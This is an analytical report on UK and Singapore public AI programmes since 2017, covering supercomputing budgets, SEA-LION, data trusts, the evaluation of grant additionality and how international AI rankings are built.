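EPSRC renewed its support in 2024 with £100 million over five years, even though a review for the council had called for changes to the institute's governance. Management then narrowed the range of projects. In December 2024 more than 90 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the institute in July 2025 to focus on defence and national security, and suggested it needed new leaders. Staff complained to the charity regulator in August, and the chief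 executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

The institute entered 2026 with core funding due to last until 2029, but Kyle had warned that the government might review the arrangement in 2026. Ministers had asked it to be a network for universities, then a national laboratory, then a defence research centre. They named it the national institute in 2017 but did not increase its budget or give it authority over AI research elsewhere, so it was always unlikely to satisfy everyone.

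### Computing power

The Sector Deal's main item for AI computing was a £10 million supercomputer at Cambridge, paid for by two research councils and the university. This was about 1% of the deal's headline figure. AI companies could also use the supercomputer, with advice from the university's staff. A group of companies and universities was also planning a set of smaller supercomputers. Singapore's 2017 announcement included a promise of shared high-performance computing but did not give an amount.

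#### Why the cost rose

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it reads text. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation:

*calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word fragments read*

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations. That was more than 10,000 times the figure for a leading translation model from 2017, the first to use the design behind GPT-3, which had needed about 2 × 10¹⁹.

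Companies kept building larger models because the results were predictable. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2020 that a language model's errors fall steadily as its size, data and computing power grow. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion, so a model with ten times the parameters should be trained on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the computing power. One large model could also replace many specialised ones, so a company could spread the cost over millions of users.

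The Cambridge machine had 360 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. If they ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, training GPT-3 on all of them would have taken nearly four years. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, became fully operational in 2025. It has 5,448 much faster chips, which could do the same training in about 40 hours if they also ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. By 2025, the largest companies were building systems with more than 100,000 such chips.

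#### The UK's correction

The UK government did not change course until 2023. In March that year, an independent review led by the AI researcher Zoubin Ghahramani reported that the UK had only 1.3% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The country had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth. The review called for at least 3,000 top AI chips for researchers and an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second.

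| Date | Decision | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | Sector Deal includes the Cambridge supercomputer | £10m |
| March 2023 | Budget promises an exascale computer and an AI Research Resource, a group of machines for AI researchers | About £900m |
| November 2023 | Government increases the AI Research Resource, including Isambard-AI | £300m |
| August 2024 | New government cancels the exascale computer in Edinburgh and further money for the AI Research Resource | £800m and £500m |
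| January 2025 | Government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 | – |
| June 2025 | Government revives the Edinburgh project | Up to £750m |

Labour ministers cancelled the £1.3 billion, saying their predecessors had announced it without putting it in a budget. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the planned supercomputer. Ten months later the government promised a national supercomputer on the same site, with nearly as much funding as the cancelled one.

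In 2026 the National Audit Office expected Archer2, the existing national supercomputer, to close 13 months before its replacement is ready, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. UKRI believes it can limit the effect on researchers. The auditors also reported that until recently there was no overall plan for replacing such machines. The ten-month cancellation probably caused part of the gap, but a government with a replacement plan would have started work on Archer2's successor earlier anyway.

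The £750 million covers building Archer2's successor and running it for five years. Archer2 mainly runs simulations, for example of the climate or new materials, and the new machine will spend much of its time on the same kind of work. A government that counted the whole sum as AI spending would therefore repeat a mistake from 2018.

From November 2023 to July 2025, UKRI's funding rules stopped projects in its infrastructure fund from bringing spending forward, even when others were running late, and £18 million went unspent. The auditors also criticised UKRI for fixing budgets before anyone understood the costs. This is especially risky for AI computers, because the price and the best choice of chip can both change between the business case and the order.

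#### Singapore's computers and SEA-LION

Singapore expanded its computing more steadily. Its National Supercomputing Centre opened its first machine in 2016. In 2019 the government promised S$200 million for upgrades. In 2024 it promised S$270 million for a further generation of machines and set aside up to S$500 million for high-performance computing. These sums may overlap, and none would pay for a model to rival those of the largest American companies.

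Electricity and land limit Singapore as much as money does. It already has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres, and Teo said in January 2026 that the government was allowing for growth of up to 50%. Singapore has therefore made it a research priority to develop AI that needs less energy and computing power. AI Singapore had earlier chosen a related theme, learning from small datasets, explaining in its list of research priorities that a small country has little data.

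AI Singapore built the SEA-LION language models with limited computing power. It released the first ones in late 2023, under a S$70 million national programme for language models. Southeast Asia has more than a thousand languages, but the leading American models were trained mostly on English. About 13% of SEA-LION's training text was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with roughly 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2.

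AI Singapore trained the first versions of its language model from scratch. The larger one had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on nearly a trillion fragments of text. By a rule-of-thumb estimate, this took about an eighth of the computing used for GPT-3. For the second version, in 2024, AI Singapore continued training Meta's Llama 3 model on 48 billion fragments chosen for the region. By the same estimate, this took about a twentieth of the computing used for the larger first model, and only 0.3% of what Meta had used to train Llama 3.

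Building on other companies' published models was a good choice for a small country. It let AI Singapore spend its money on regional text and tests, which large companies had neglected, rather than on repeating Meta's work. But AI Singapore depends on other companies continuing to publish their models. It has managed this risk by switching suppliers, from Meta to Google and, for one version in 2025, to Alibaba.

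An objection that is harder to answer is that the leading general models have also improved in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. SEA-LION is worth its cost only where it still performs better, costs less to run, or can run on an organisation's own computers when data must stay on site. Teo reported that SEA-LION and A*STAR's MERaLiON models had attracted many users, but it would be more useful to know how many organisations still prefer them after trying the alternatives.

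#### What planners could have known

Planners in 2017 had good reason to expect that AI would need more computing power. Singapore's officials listed more powerful computers among the causes of the AI boom. Hall and Pesenti recommended that UK research bodies coordinate their demand for computing and negotiate for it together. In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence that larger models and more data improved results predictably.

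The Sector Deal praised London-based DeepMind for a program that taught itself to play Go better than its predecessor. In May 2018, three weeks after the deal, OpenAI estimated that this program had needed several thousand times as much computing as the 2017 translation model. OpenAI also calculated that the computing used for the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months.

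But it was much harder to know how much computing power to buy. Anyone who had extended OpenAI's trend for five years would have predicted that the largest training runs would grow by more than 100,000 times, while outside estimates suggest that they grew by about a hundred times. Few people expected language models to become the main use for this computing power. Chips bought in 2018 would also have been badly out of date by 2023, so a £500 million machine might have been a waste.

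The planners can fairly be blamed for setting no date to reconsider buying a giant computer, but not for going without one in 2018. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and made the trend hard to miss, yet the UK's review came out almost three years later. A programme could have started with £10 million, rented extra capacity from cloud companies, and reviewed demand every year.

### Data and data trusts

UK ministers thought poor access to data might hold AI back more than a lack of computing power. Some of the most valuable data is private or commercially sensitive, and organisations that could benefit from sharing it often don't trust each other. Hall and Pesenti proposed data trusts as a remedy. In the Open Data Institute's version, an independent body decides on behalf of everyone involved who may use the shared data and for what purpose.

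The institute tested the idea in three pilots, which ended in 2019:

- **Illegal wildlife trade:** conservation groups considered pooling photographs and sound recordings to train software that recognises protected species.
- **Food waste:** food companies looked at sharing data on what they sold and threw away.
- **Greenwich:** the borough and London's city government examined data from parking spaces and from heating systems in council housing.

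The institute found that the organisations were interested, but that a trust takes a lot of work to set up and needs a source of income. Its legal advisers concluded that English trust law, under which one person manages property for another, was a poor fit for data, and that contracts or an ordinary company could be used instead. The institute advised organisations to consider simpler arrangements first, since many could share data without creating a new body.

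The pilots were still useful as a cheap test of an idea that ministers might otherwise have rolled out nationally. But they stopped at the design stage, so they could not show whether sharing data would have improved an AI system or reduced food waste. Later experiments relied partly on charitable money, through a data trusts initiative that began at Cambridge in 2020. The government moved on to other plans, most recently a National Data Library to make public data easier for researchers to use.

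The developers of large language models mostly avoided the problem by collecting text from the public internet, which led to disputes over copyright. Data sharing matters more in fields where the useful records are private, above all in medicine. In Singapore's health challenge, researchers used ten years of records from 54,933 patients at six clinics for PERDICT.AI's module on choosing medicines, according to *Diabetes medication recommendation system using patient similarity analytics*. An ethics board approved the study and waived individual consent because the researchers had removed identifying details. They didn't need a data trust because the clinics belonged to one public healthcare group that was part of the project.

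## Testing whether the money made a difference

Firms that win grants usually go on to do more research, hire people and raise money. Some of this would have happened anyway, and economists call the part caused by the public spending additionality. Nobody can observe what a funded firm would have done without its grant, so evaluators estimate it from a control group of similar firms that didn't get one.

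The basic procedure has five steps:

1. State the outcome in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later.
2. Build a control group. Unsuccessful applicants are the usual choice, because they wanted to do similar work and went to the trouble of applying.
3. Measure the outcome in both groups before the grants start and again after they end.
4. Subtract the control group's change from the funded group's change.
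5. Ask what else could explain the difference. Reviewers try to pick the strongest applicants, who might have pulled ahead anyway (selection), and one very successful firm can dominate an average (an outlier).

The subtraction gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without any grants.

### The robotics programme

The consultancy Technopolis and the polling company Ipsos MORI published the final evaluation of Robots for a Safer World as *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023). They surveyed funded and unsuccessful applicants in late 2018, a year later, and in the winter of 2022 to 2023. They took the figures for equity investment, the money investors pay for a share in a company, from a commercial database.

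| Average per applicant, unless stated | Funded | Unsuccessful | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R&D spending a year | £2.66m to £1.48m | £2.02m to £0.675m | +£0.17m |
| Technology readiness level | Up one level | No change | +1 level |
| Turnover a year | £3.6m to £2.7m | £3.1m to £2.3m | –£0.1m |
| Exports as a share of turnover | 12% to 21% | 9% to 32% | –14 points |
| Equity raised since 2018, all applicants | £1,034m | £85m | No comparable "before" figure |

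#### Research spending

One aim was to increase R&D spending on robotics for extreme environments. This spending fell by £1.18 million a year among funded applicants, but by about £1.35 million among unsuccessful ones. The difference is a net gain of about £0.17 million a year for each funded applicant. A before-and-after comparison of funded applicants alone would suggest that the grants did harm.

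This result holds only if both groups would have lost the same number of pounds without grants. The control group lost two-thirds of its spending. If the funded group would have lost the same proportion, its spending would have fallen to £0.89 million, and the gain would be £0.59 million, more than three times the first estimate. The survey can't show which assumption is right.

The survey also had few respondents. The final round produced 85 replies, 50 from funded applicants and 35 from unsuccessful ones, and response rates were mostly between 9% and 14%. A quarter of the telephone numbers for the original applicants no longer worked, and some people barely remembered an application from five years earlier. Only 47 of the replies (34 funded and 13 unsuccessful) came from applicants to the original programme, and the rest came from applicants to a later extension.

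The respondents had also changed. The earlier rounds included academics, while the last covered only businesses. Applicants to the university-led research hubs made up just over half of the respondents behind the earlier spending figures, but only 14 of the 47 in the last round. They had reported much larger budgets than other applicants, so some of the fall in spending probably reflects the change in who answered the telephone survey. Subtracting the control group's results from the funded group's doesn't remove this problem, because hub applicants were a fifth of the final funded group and more than half of the final control group.

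The first survey, which supplied the "before" figures, also took place about a year after the first projects began, when the funded group's spending already included the grants. Grants for joint projects and demonstrations averaged £106,000 a year, so part of the later fall in spending may be due to grants running out.

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI conclude that the programme "may have stabilised" spending that would otherwise have dropped sharply, but they advise caution because different samples gave different results. Only 13 funded applicants and four unsuccessful ones gave spending figures in all three rounds.

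Spending on the projects themselves gives a clearer result. The median funded firm had spent £25,000 on its project when it applied and £500,000 by the final survey, while the median unsuccessful firm stayed at £30,000. The £500,000 includes the grant, but 30 of the 33 firms with usable figures had spent more than their grant, typically by £366,000. The grants clearly got projects done, but it is less clear that firms did more research overall, because a firm could have paid its share by cutting another project.

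#### Technology readiness

The evaluators write that funded projects rose by one technology readiness level on average, from designing a proof of concept to demonstrating it at a test site, while projects that did not win funding stayed at the same level. Their chart shows a larger rise for funded projects, from 3.3 to 5.7. The average in the second survey was 4.6, so the text may date from that stage.

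In the same chart, the average readiness of unsuccessful projects falls from 3.6 to 2.0. Subtracting that fall from the change among successful projects would give a gain of four levels, which is not credible because technologies rarely become less ready. The final average also came from only four unsuccessful projects, in a different sample from the earlier ones. A gain of between one and 2.4 levels is more plausible, and it is the programme's best-supported result.

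#### Turnover and exports

Better technology had not yet led to higher sales. Turnover from robotics in extreme environments fell by about the same amount in the funded and control groups, so the net effect was close to zero. The 15 firms that answered all three surveys showed a gain of £1.2 million, but only four of them were in the control group.

Funded firms did worse on exports than unsuccessful applicants. The evaluation reports the difference as –5 percentage points, but its own figures give –14. The evaluators suggest that the programme may have led firms to concentrate on British customers, though they have no further evidence for this.

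The case studies help explain the weak sales. Headlight AI and its partners developed a drone system for inspecting old mines beneath railway lines, but Network Rail, the intended user, decided not to take it further. University of Manchester researchers built a robot that checks floors for radioactive contamination and tested it at the Sellafield nuclear site, but a commercial dispute stopped its deployment. Only three of the 12 case studies that the evaluators followed over time gave concrete evidence of extra turnover.

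#### When a few firms dominate

Funded applicants raised £1,034 million in equity, compared with £85 million for the control group, which makes investment the programme's greatest apparent success. However, £591 million of the funded group's total is a single entry for corporate investment in firms that were project partners, and £253 million went to Astroscale, the Japanese company that removes space debris. If these two amounts don't overlap, the other funded applicants raised about £190 million.

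That is about £1.5 million per applicant, compared with £0.9 million in the control group. A fair test would also remove the largest deals from the control group, which might change the gap again. Astroscale had raised £19 million before the programme started, so investors were already interested. It is also a Japanese group, so the money it raises isn't necessarily for use in Britain.

The evaluation also describes 131 funded companies and 95 unsuccessful applicants as having raised equity. Its table labels these figures as the numbers of private-sector applicants, which is more plausible because only seven funded companies had raised equity by 2020.

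The survey is missing one outlier, Wootzano, a start-up in County Durham that received a grant for work on robots in extreme environments and then used its technology to pack fruit. In 2021 it announced a deal worth more than £300 million. A single firm like this could reverse the result on turnover. If Wootzano had answered the survey and reported turnover of, for example, £30 million a year, the funded group's average would have risen by about £0.8 million. However, it had only 14 employees at the end of 2022, so it had probably delivered little of the order by then.

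Evaluators used medians to limit the influence of outliers when they assessed the programme's extension into fields such as farming and construction. Median turnover from robotics and AI rose by £82,500 among 16 funded applicants and by £62,500 among 22 unsuccessful ones. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI count the £20,000 difference as a positive effect, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

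Follow-on funding totals cannot replace these comparisons. The four university hubs reported £118 million of further funding, 98% of it from public sources. The evaluation reports £79.9 million of matching funds for the whole programme, mainly from businesses. This supports the view that UKRI's much larger figure of £500 million includes other kinds of money.

### AI in services and health

The £20 million programme for AI in law, accountancy and insurance had a simpler test. UKRI's *ISCF Next Generation Services Evaluation* (2023) found that 22% of participating businesses secured at least one equity deal, against 7% of unsuccessful applicants. The difference is large, although investors and grant reviewers may have favoured the same firms for the same reasons. Participants' annual R&D spending also rose from £100,000 to £605,000, but this before-and-after figure has no comparison group.

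UKRI (2023) also asked unsuccessful applicants what they did next, and half had not gone ahead with their projects. This is a cheap and useful measure of additionality. If the funded projects were like the rejected ones, about half of them would have gone ahead without public money, perhaps on a smaller scale or more slowly. The true share may be higher, because other backers might also have preferred the proposals that reviewers chose.

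Evidence on the health data programme is weaker. The number of companies active in precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, rose by 41% from 305 to 430 in about four years. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the rise can't be credited to the fund alone. A growing industry would have gained companies anyway, and a count for the whole industry has no control group.

### The Challenge Fund as a whole

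Puri and colleagues had far more data for their evaluation of the whole Challenge Fund, in which most projects did not involve AI. They linked UKRI's records of grants and applications to a commercial database of company investment. The linked data covered 5,770 organisations, about 40% of them funded, and did not depend on telephone responses.

The funded firms were larger on average than the unsuccessful ones, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. Puri and colleagues instead used propensity score matching. They estimated each applicant's chance of winning a grant from its age, size, region, industry, year and Challenge, and whether it had been through a start-up accelerator. They then compared each funded firm with the ten unsuccessful applicants whose estimated chances were closest to its own.

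| Effect on external investment | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of raising any | +1.7 points | +2.3 points | +3.8 points |
| Amount, among firms that raised some | +25% | +17% | +57% |

The first two effects on the amount are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 57% effect is statistically significant, and the effect for firms with up to 50 employees is larger, at 79%.

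#### How solid the 57% is

The estimate comes from 308 funded and 335 unsuccessful firms that had raised money, a small part of the dataset. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to nearly 140%. The estimate stayed between 42% and 62% when the evaluators changed the characteristics they used for matching. It was about the same size but no longer statistically significant when they matched each funded firm with only one unsuccessful firm. An increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

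Selection is the main remaining problem. Matching can make two groups of firms alike in age and size, but not in the quality of their ideas or managers. UKRI's reviewers scored firms on that quality, but the evaluators did not use those scores in the matching. UKRI could use them to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off, as Howell did with US energy grants.

The 57% figure also excludes firms that raised nothing, even though the grants affected which firms raised money. If a grant helped a weaker firm raise a small amount, that firm lowered the funded group's average, and the 57% is too low.

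#### From 57% to £1.2 billion

Funded firms raised £3.6 billion in the three years after their first grant. If a grant increases investment by 57%, about 36% of what a funded firm raised was due to the grant (0.57 ÷ 1.57). Applying this share to firms with three full years of data, and smaller shares to firms funded later, gives about £1.2 billion of investment due to the grants. The evaluators also estimate that about 80 firms would have raised nothing without the fund, which adds between £40 million and £133 million.

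The £1.2 billion is less certain than the 57%. The evaluators gave every firm equal weight when estimating the 57%, but then applied it to the total raised, which depends heavily on a few companies. Six companies that raised more than £100 million each account for £325 million of the £1.2 billion, or about a quarter. Even if a typical firm raised 57% more because of its grant, a company that raised £150 million might well have raised more than £95 million without one. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead of 57% would give an estimate anywhere from under £0.2 billion to about £1.9 billion.

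Puri and colleagues think the calculation does not overstate the effect on large firms, because the percentage gain seemed to rise with the number of employees. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that firms with up to 50 employees gained the most.

Some of the investment that funded firms raised may also have come at other firms' expense. If investors had a fixed amount to spend on British technology companies and used the grants as a guide, funded firms gained what unsuccessful applicants lost. The comparison would then count the same money twice, as a gain for the funded group and a loss for the control group, although the country would have gained nothing. This is less likely because overseas investors supplied at least 31% of the money that applicants raised between 2017 and 2024. The source of another 35% is unknown.

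#### Why co-investment is a different measure

UKRI's £6.25 billion co-investment figure is about five times the £1.2 billion. It is a gross total of what partners put in alongside the grants, calculated without a control group, so it includes money that companies would have spent on the same research anyway. Some of the co-investment was also required to get a grant, which partly explains the high total.

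The £1.2 billion is an estimate of extra money that funded firms raised from outside investors and lenders. Subtracting it from the £6.25 billion doesn't show how much co-investment would have happened anyway, because the two figures cover different money and use different methods. A car maker that pays for its part of a battery project out of profits adds to the £6.25 billion but raises nothing from investors. A start-up that sells shares two years after its project ends may add only to the £3.6 billion from which the £1.2 billion comes.

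For each pound of the government's £2.6 billion, there was £2.40 of co-investment and about 46p of extra outside investment within three years. Ministers can use the co-investment figure to show that industry took part. The extra investment figure is closer to a measure of the fund's effect, but it measures spending rather than results.

#### Few products on the market

Across 12 Challenges, funded projects rose by an average of 2.4 technology readiness levels, and a third of projects reached levels 7 to 9. The 2.4 figure, which the UK Government features prominently in an infographic about the fund, compares projects before and after funding. In the four Challenges with a comparison group, funded projects rose by 1.5 levels more than projects that had applied unsuccessfully, which is a better estimate of the fund's effect.

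Participants in a Challenge on immersive entertainment reported a 200% increase in productivity, but unsuccessful applicants reported a 104% increase, so about half of the participants' increase would probably have happened anyway.

Puri and colleagues found little evidence of products in full commercial use, but it may have been too early to see any, because many Challenges had finished less than 18 months before the evaluation. When their projects closed, 57% of companies and other non-academic participants expected to launch a new product within three years, and many others answered "don't know".

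More than half of the participants blamed a lack of money for the next stage. The evaluators recommend reserving 15 to 20% of a future programme for late trials, certification and first full-scale plants. That would help where money is the obstacle, but grant recipients have an interest in saying that it is. In robotics, potential users also cited safety and their customers' attitudes as obstacles. Firms need evidence from use to get autonomous machines approved, but they can't collect it without approval. Access to test sites and early work with regulators may help more with this problem than larger grants.

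A further phase of the evaluation, covering business results and value for money, was due to start in January 2026. By August 2026, the UK Government had listed no report from that phase on the evaluation's page, and the latest addition was the infographic in June. It is therefore still unclear whether the fund was worth its cost. Nobody had estimated the robotics programme's value for money before it started, either.

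UKRI has also invited bids for a five-year evaluation of EPSRC's AI investments from 2013 to 2029. The evaluation is due to start with the period up to 2024, so it should cover much of the deal's research council funding, which the Challenge Fund evaluation leaves out.

### How Singapore could test its programme

In February 2026 the member of parliament He Ting Ru asked whether Singapore's extra US$50 million for AI apprenticeships and fellowships had met its objectives, and how the government had judged this. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied with the number of apprentices, the share who found AI jobs and the number of fellowships. It did not say directly whether the objectives had been met, or mention any comparison with similar people outside the schemes. The ministry would probably have cited such a comparison if the government had made one.

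A test of 100 Experiments, AI Singapore's scheme for company projects, would be fairly easy, because a committee accepts or rejects each proposal. It could work like this:

1. **Outcome:** whether the company has an AI system in regular use two years after applying. Turnover and the number of AI staff could be secondary outcomes.
2. **Control group:** companies whose proposals the committee turned down, especially those that only just missed.
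3. **Measurement:** the readiness index that AI Singapore already uses when companies apply, repeated after two years for both groups, together with tax records.
4. **Subtraction:** the change among accepted companies minus the change among rejected ones.
5. **Checks:** the same calculation without the largest companies, and separately for each reason for rejection.

Different reasons for rejection bias the result in opposite directions. AI Singapore turns down problems that a ready-made product can solve, and a company rejected for this may buy the product and be using AI within a month. Including it in the comparison group would make the scheme look less effective. A company without usable data is unlikely to adopt AI soon, so including it would make the scheme look more effective. The best comparison is with sound proposals that AI Singapore had no engineers for.

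AI Singapore had probably approved 133 projects by January 2024. Comparing the companies behind them with the same number of rejected companies could reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in the use of AI, for example 57% against 40%. It could not detect a modest effect on turnover, which varies too much between companies. If only 12% of companies replied, as in the UK robotics survey, each group would have about 16 companies, too few for a useful test. Before the committee decides, AI Singapore should therefore require every applicant to agree to a short follow-up and to the use of its tax records.

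A newer UK scheme helps small and medium-sized firms train staff in AI. The *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* includes interviews with unsuccessful applicants, and the evaluators plan to link the scheme's data to national administrative records later. However, the scheme awarded only £381,096 of its £7.4 million across 181 claims, or about £2,100 each, and even excellent records are unlikely to show how such a small grant affected a company.

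Evaluators can also use a result in percentage points to calculate the cost of each additional company using AI. Suppose that 20% of both groups used AI when they applied, and that two years later the share was 70% among accepted companies and 45% among rejected ones. For every 100 companies accepted, 25 more would be using AI because of the scheme. At the current maximum grant of S$150,000, each of those 25 would have cost up to S$600,000. That might be too much for a system with one user but cheap for a dental product used in 150 clinics, so evaluators should separately count the customers of companies that sell AI.

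AI Singapore could remove most of the selection problem by using a lottery. When the committee has more good proposals than engineers, it could accept the best outright and draw lots among the next group. The companies that lost the draw could apply again after two years, and their results in the meantime would show what similar companies do without the scheme.

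## What the programmes did for national standing in AI

An evaluation of grants can show what changed for the firms that won them. Ministers also wanted to strengthen the whole country's position in AI, and they like to cite international rankings as evidence of progress. But "strong in AI" has at least six meanings, and a country can do well on one while falling behind on another.

### What a country can be good at

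| Strength | Usual measure | UK's aim in 2018 | Singapore's aim in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models | Number of notable new models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Research | Papers, citations and patents | Yes, through grants and the Alan Turing Institute | Yes, "deep" research capability |
| Private investment | Money raised by AI companies | Yes, to be the best place to start and grow an AI business | Indirectly, through partner bodies that attract and back firms |
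| Skilled people | AI specialists per head | Yes, with a target for PhD places | Yes, without a target |
| Use by firms | Share of firms using AI | Yes, but with little of the money | Yes, with a target of 100 projects |
| Influence on rules | No agreed measure | Yes, to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data | No |

UK ministers wanted almost everything on this list, while Singapore's officials concentrated on research, people and the use of AI by firms. Neither government promised to build the world's leading AI models, although many people now judge a country's AI policy mainly by whether it produces them.

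### How rankings are built

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The 2019 edition had 11 measures in areas such as governance, data and skills, according to DataIQ's *The UK is AI ready according to index*. By 2024 the index had 40 indicators and covered 188 countries, The Tashkent Times reported.

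The Global AI Index, from the news company Tortoise Media, covers 83 countries and uses 122 indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) note in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* that some of these indicators, such as total public spending on R&D, are not specific to AI.

Their own tool, from Stanford University, is easier to take apart because they published every weight. The 2024 edition compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, economy and policy. The calculation has three steps:

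1. Put each indicator on a scale from 0 (the lowest country) to 100 (the highest). A country's score is 100 × (its value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).
2. Take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar.
3. Take a weighted average of the pillars.

In 2023 the US produced 61 notable AI models, more than any other country, and so scored 100 on that indicator. China produced 15 and scored about 25, assuming the lowest country produced none. Because scores are relative to the leading country, a country's score can fall when the US increases its lead, even if the country's own performance has not declined.

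The weights are the judgement of four senior members of the Stanford team, who each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10. The tool uses the median weights, but users can set their own.

#### Points for having a strategy

One of the 42 indicators records only whether a country has a national AI strategy. It makes up 38% of the policy pillar, which is 11% of the total, so having a strategy is worth 4.4 points out of 100. The same calculation gives a maximum of 3.7 points for notable models and 3.6 for private investment. A country therefore gained more from publishing a strategy than the US gained from either its 61 notable models or the $67 billion its AI companies raised that year.

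Singapore and the UK had both published strategies by then. Singapore received 4.4 points for its strategy, almost a quarter of its total score of 18.15. The UK also received 2.6 points because members of its Parliament mentioned AI more often than legislators anywhere else. Its strategy and these mentions together accounted for about a quarter of its 27.21 points.

There is a case for counting strategies, since a government with a plan may coordinate its ministries better. But a yes-or-no indicator gives the same credit for a plan that ministers drop after two years as for one they carry out. A minister who cites such a ranking as proof that a strategy worked is partly citing the fact that the strategy exists. (Most of the countries near the top also have one, so these points do more to separate them from countries without a strategy than from each other.)

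Fattorini and colleagues also list government AI budgets among the measures they lacked. If a later edition includes announced budgets, governments could earn points for headline figures like the UK's £0.95 billion.

The tool leaves out the share of firms that use AI, because too few countries have comparable surveys. Even if Singapore had fully succeeded in getting local companies to use AI, it would not have gained any points for that directly.

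#### Dividing by population

The 2024 edition ranked the UK third and Singapore tenth for 2023. When the team adjusted the indicators for population, Singapore rose to second with 43.72 points, behind Luxembourg and ahead of the US, which had 27.29. The UK dropped out of the top three.

The total shows how much AI activity a country has, which matters to a company looking for a large pool of engineers. The figure per head is a better guide to how well a small country uses what it has, but a single event can distort it. For example, Singapore produced one notable model in 2025 and the US produced 59, which is about one for every six million people in each country, even though the two are not equally capable of building models.

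### Where the two countries stood, then and now

In the AI Sector Deal, the UK government cited the first Oxford Insights index, from 2017, which ranked the UK first. That ranking predates the deal, so it can't be evidence that the deal worked. Singapore came first in the second edition, Oxford Insights' *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (2019), with a score of 9.186 to the UK's 9.069. Holyrood's *UK knocked off top spot in international AI ranking* (2019) presented this as a narrow defeat. But the 2017 edition had covered only OECD members, which excluded Singapore, so the UK lost first place to a country it had not been ranked against before.

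The rankings changed again in more recent editions. Singapore scored 84.25 in 2024, according to Databoks' *Singapore the Most AI Ready East Asian Nation*. Credit Libanais lists the top five for 2025, with the UK second at 77.64 and Germany fifth at 75.50. Singapore is not among them, so its score must have fallen by at least 8.75 points in a year. The 2025 index used different components, including one for the spread of AI through the economy, which Context.ph calls "development and diffusion". The new method is a more likely explanation for the fall than a sudden decline in Singapore's government.

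The effect of a new method is clearer in Stanford's rankings. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators, down from 42 to 23 according to AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reported that the UK rose from sixth place for 2023 to fifth for 2024 in the new edition. The previous edition had placed the UK third for 2023, so revising the tool and its data lowered the country's 2023 rank by three places.

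The scores are also very close, with only 0.21 points between the UK and Singapore in the new edition and 1.7 points between fourth place and tenth. In the 2024 edition, having a strategy earned a country more than twice that many points.

Two other rankings from 2026 use still broader definitions. The business school IMD's *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) combines AI with digital technology in general. The US, Singapore and the Netherlands took the top three places, according to a Russian news agency report, ПРАЙМ's *IMD назвала США, Сингапур и Нидерланды самыми развитыми странами в сфере ИИ* (2026). An opinion article, Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), ranks countries by how well AI works in places such as factories, ports and hospitals. It puts Singapore fourth and the US tenth.

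| Ranking | UK | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2017 | 1st | Not covered |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2019 | 2nd | 1st |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 2nd | Outside the top five |
| AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 edition (2023 data) | 3rd | 10th |
| The same, per head | Outside the top three | 2nd |
| AI Vibrancy Tool, 2025 edition (2024 data) | 5th | 6th |
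| IMD, 2026 | Outside the top three | In the top three |
| Fierce Network, 2026 | Outside the top ten | 4th |

Both countries are clearly among the stronger ones outside the US and China, but the table can't show whether either has improved since 2017, because no row covers the same indicators, countries and weights in both periods.

#### Models, money, people and use

The figures behind the rankings are more informative. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* counts notable models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. In 2025 the US had 59, China 35, South Korea eight, and the UK and Singapore one each.

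According to an earlier edition of the same report, AI companies raised about $3.8 billion in private investment in the UK in 2023, $1.1 billion in Singapore and $67 billion in the US. Singapore's total was roughly $190 per head, close to the US figure of $200, while the UK's was roughly $56. US investment rose to $285.9 billion in 2025.

Singapore is also strong in people. Stanford HAI names Switzerland and Singapore as the world leaders in AI researchers and developers per head.

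Surveys of AI use by firms don't show which country is ahead, because the questions and the mix of firms differ. IMDA surveys found that the share of Singapore's small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and from 44% to 62.5% among larger firms. In the ONS's business survey, the share of UK firms using AI rose from about 9% in September 2023 to 23% two years later. These figures show that much of the growth came after ChatGPT's release, which was more than four years after both programmes began.

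In Singapore, which builds hardly any AI, 61% of people use generative AI, a higher share than the country's income would predict. The US builds most of the leading models but ranks only 24th in use, at 28.3%.

### Whether the programmes caused any of this

In its one-year update on the deal, the UK government described the state of the industry alongside its own achievements. It said that venture capital investment in UK AI companies had risen "almost sixfold over the last 5 years", and that in 2018 these companies had raised nearly twice as much as those in France and Germany combined.

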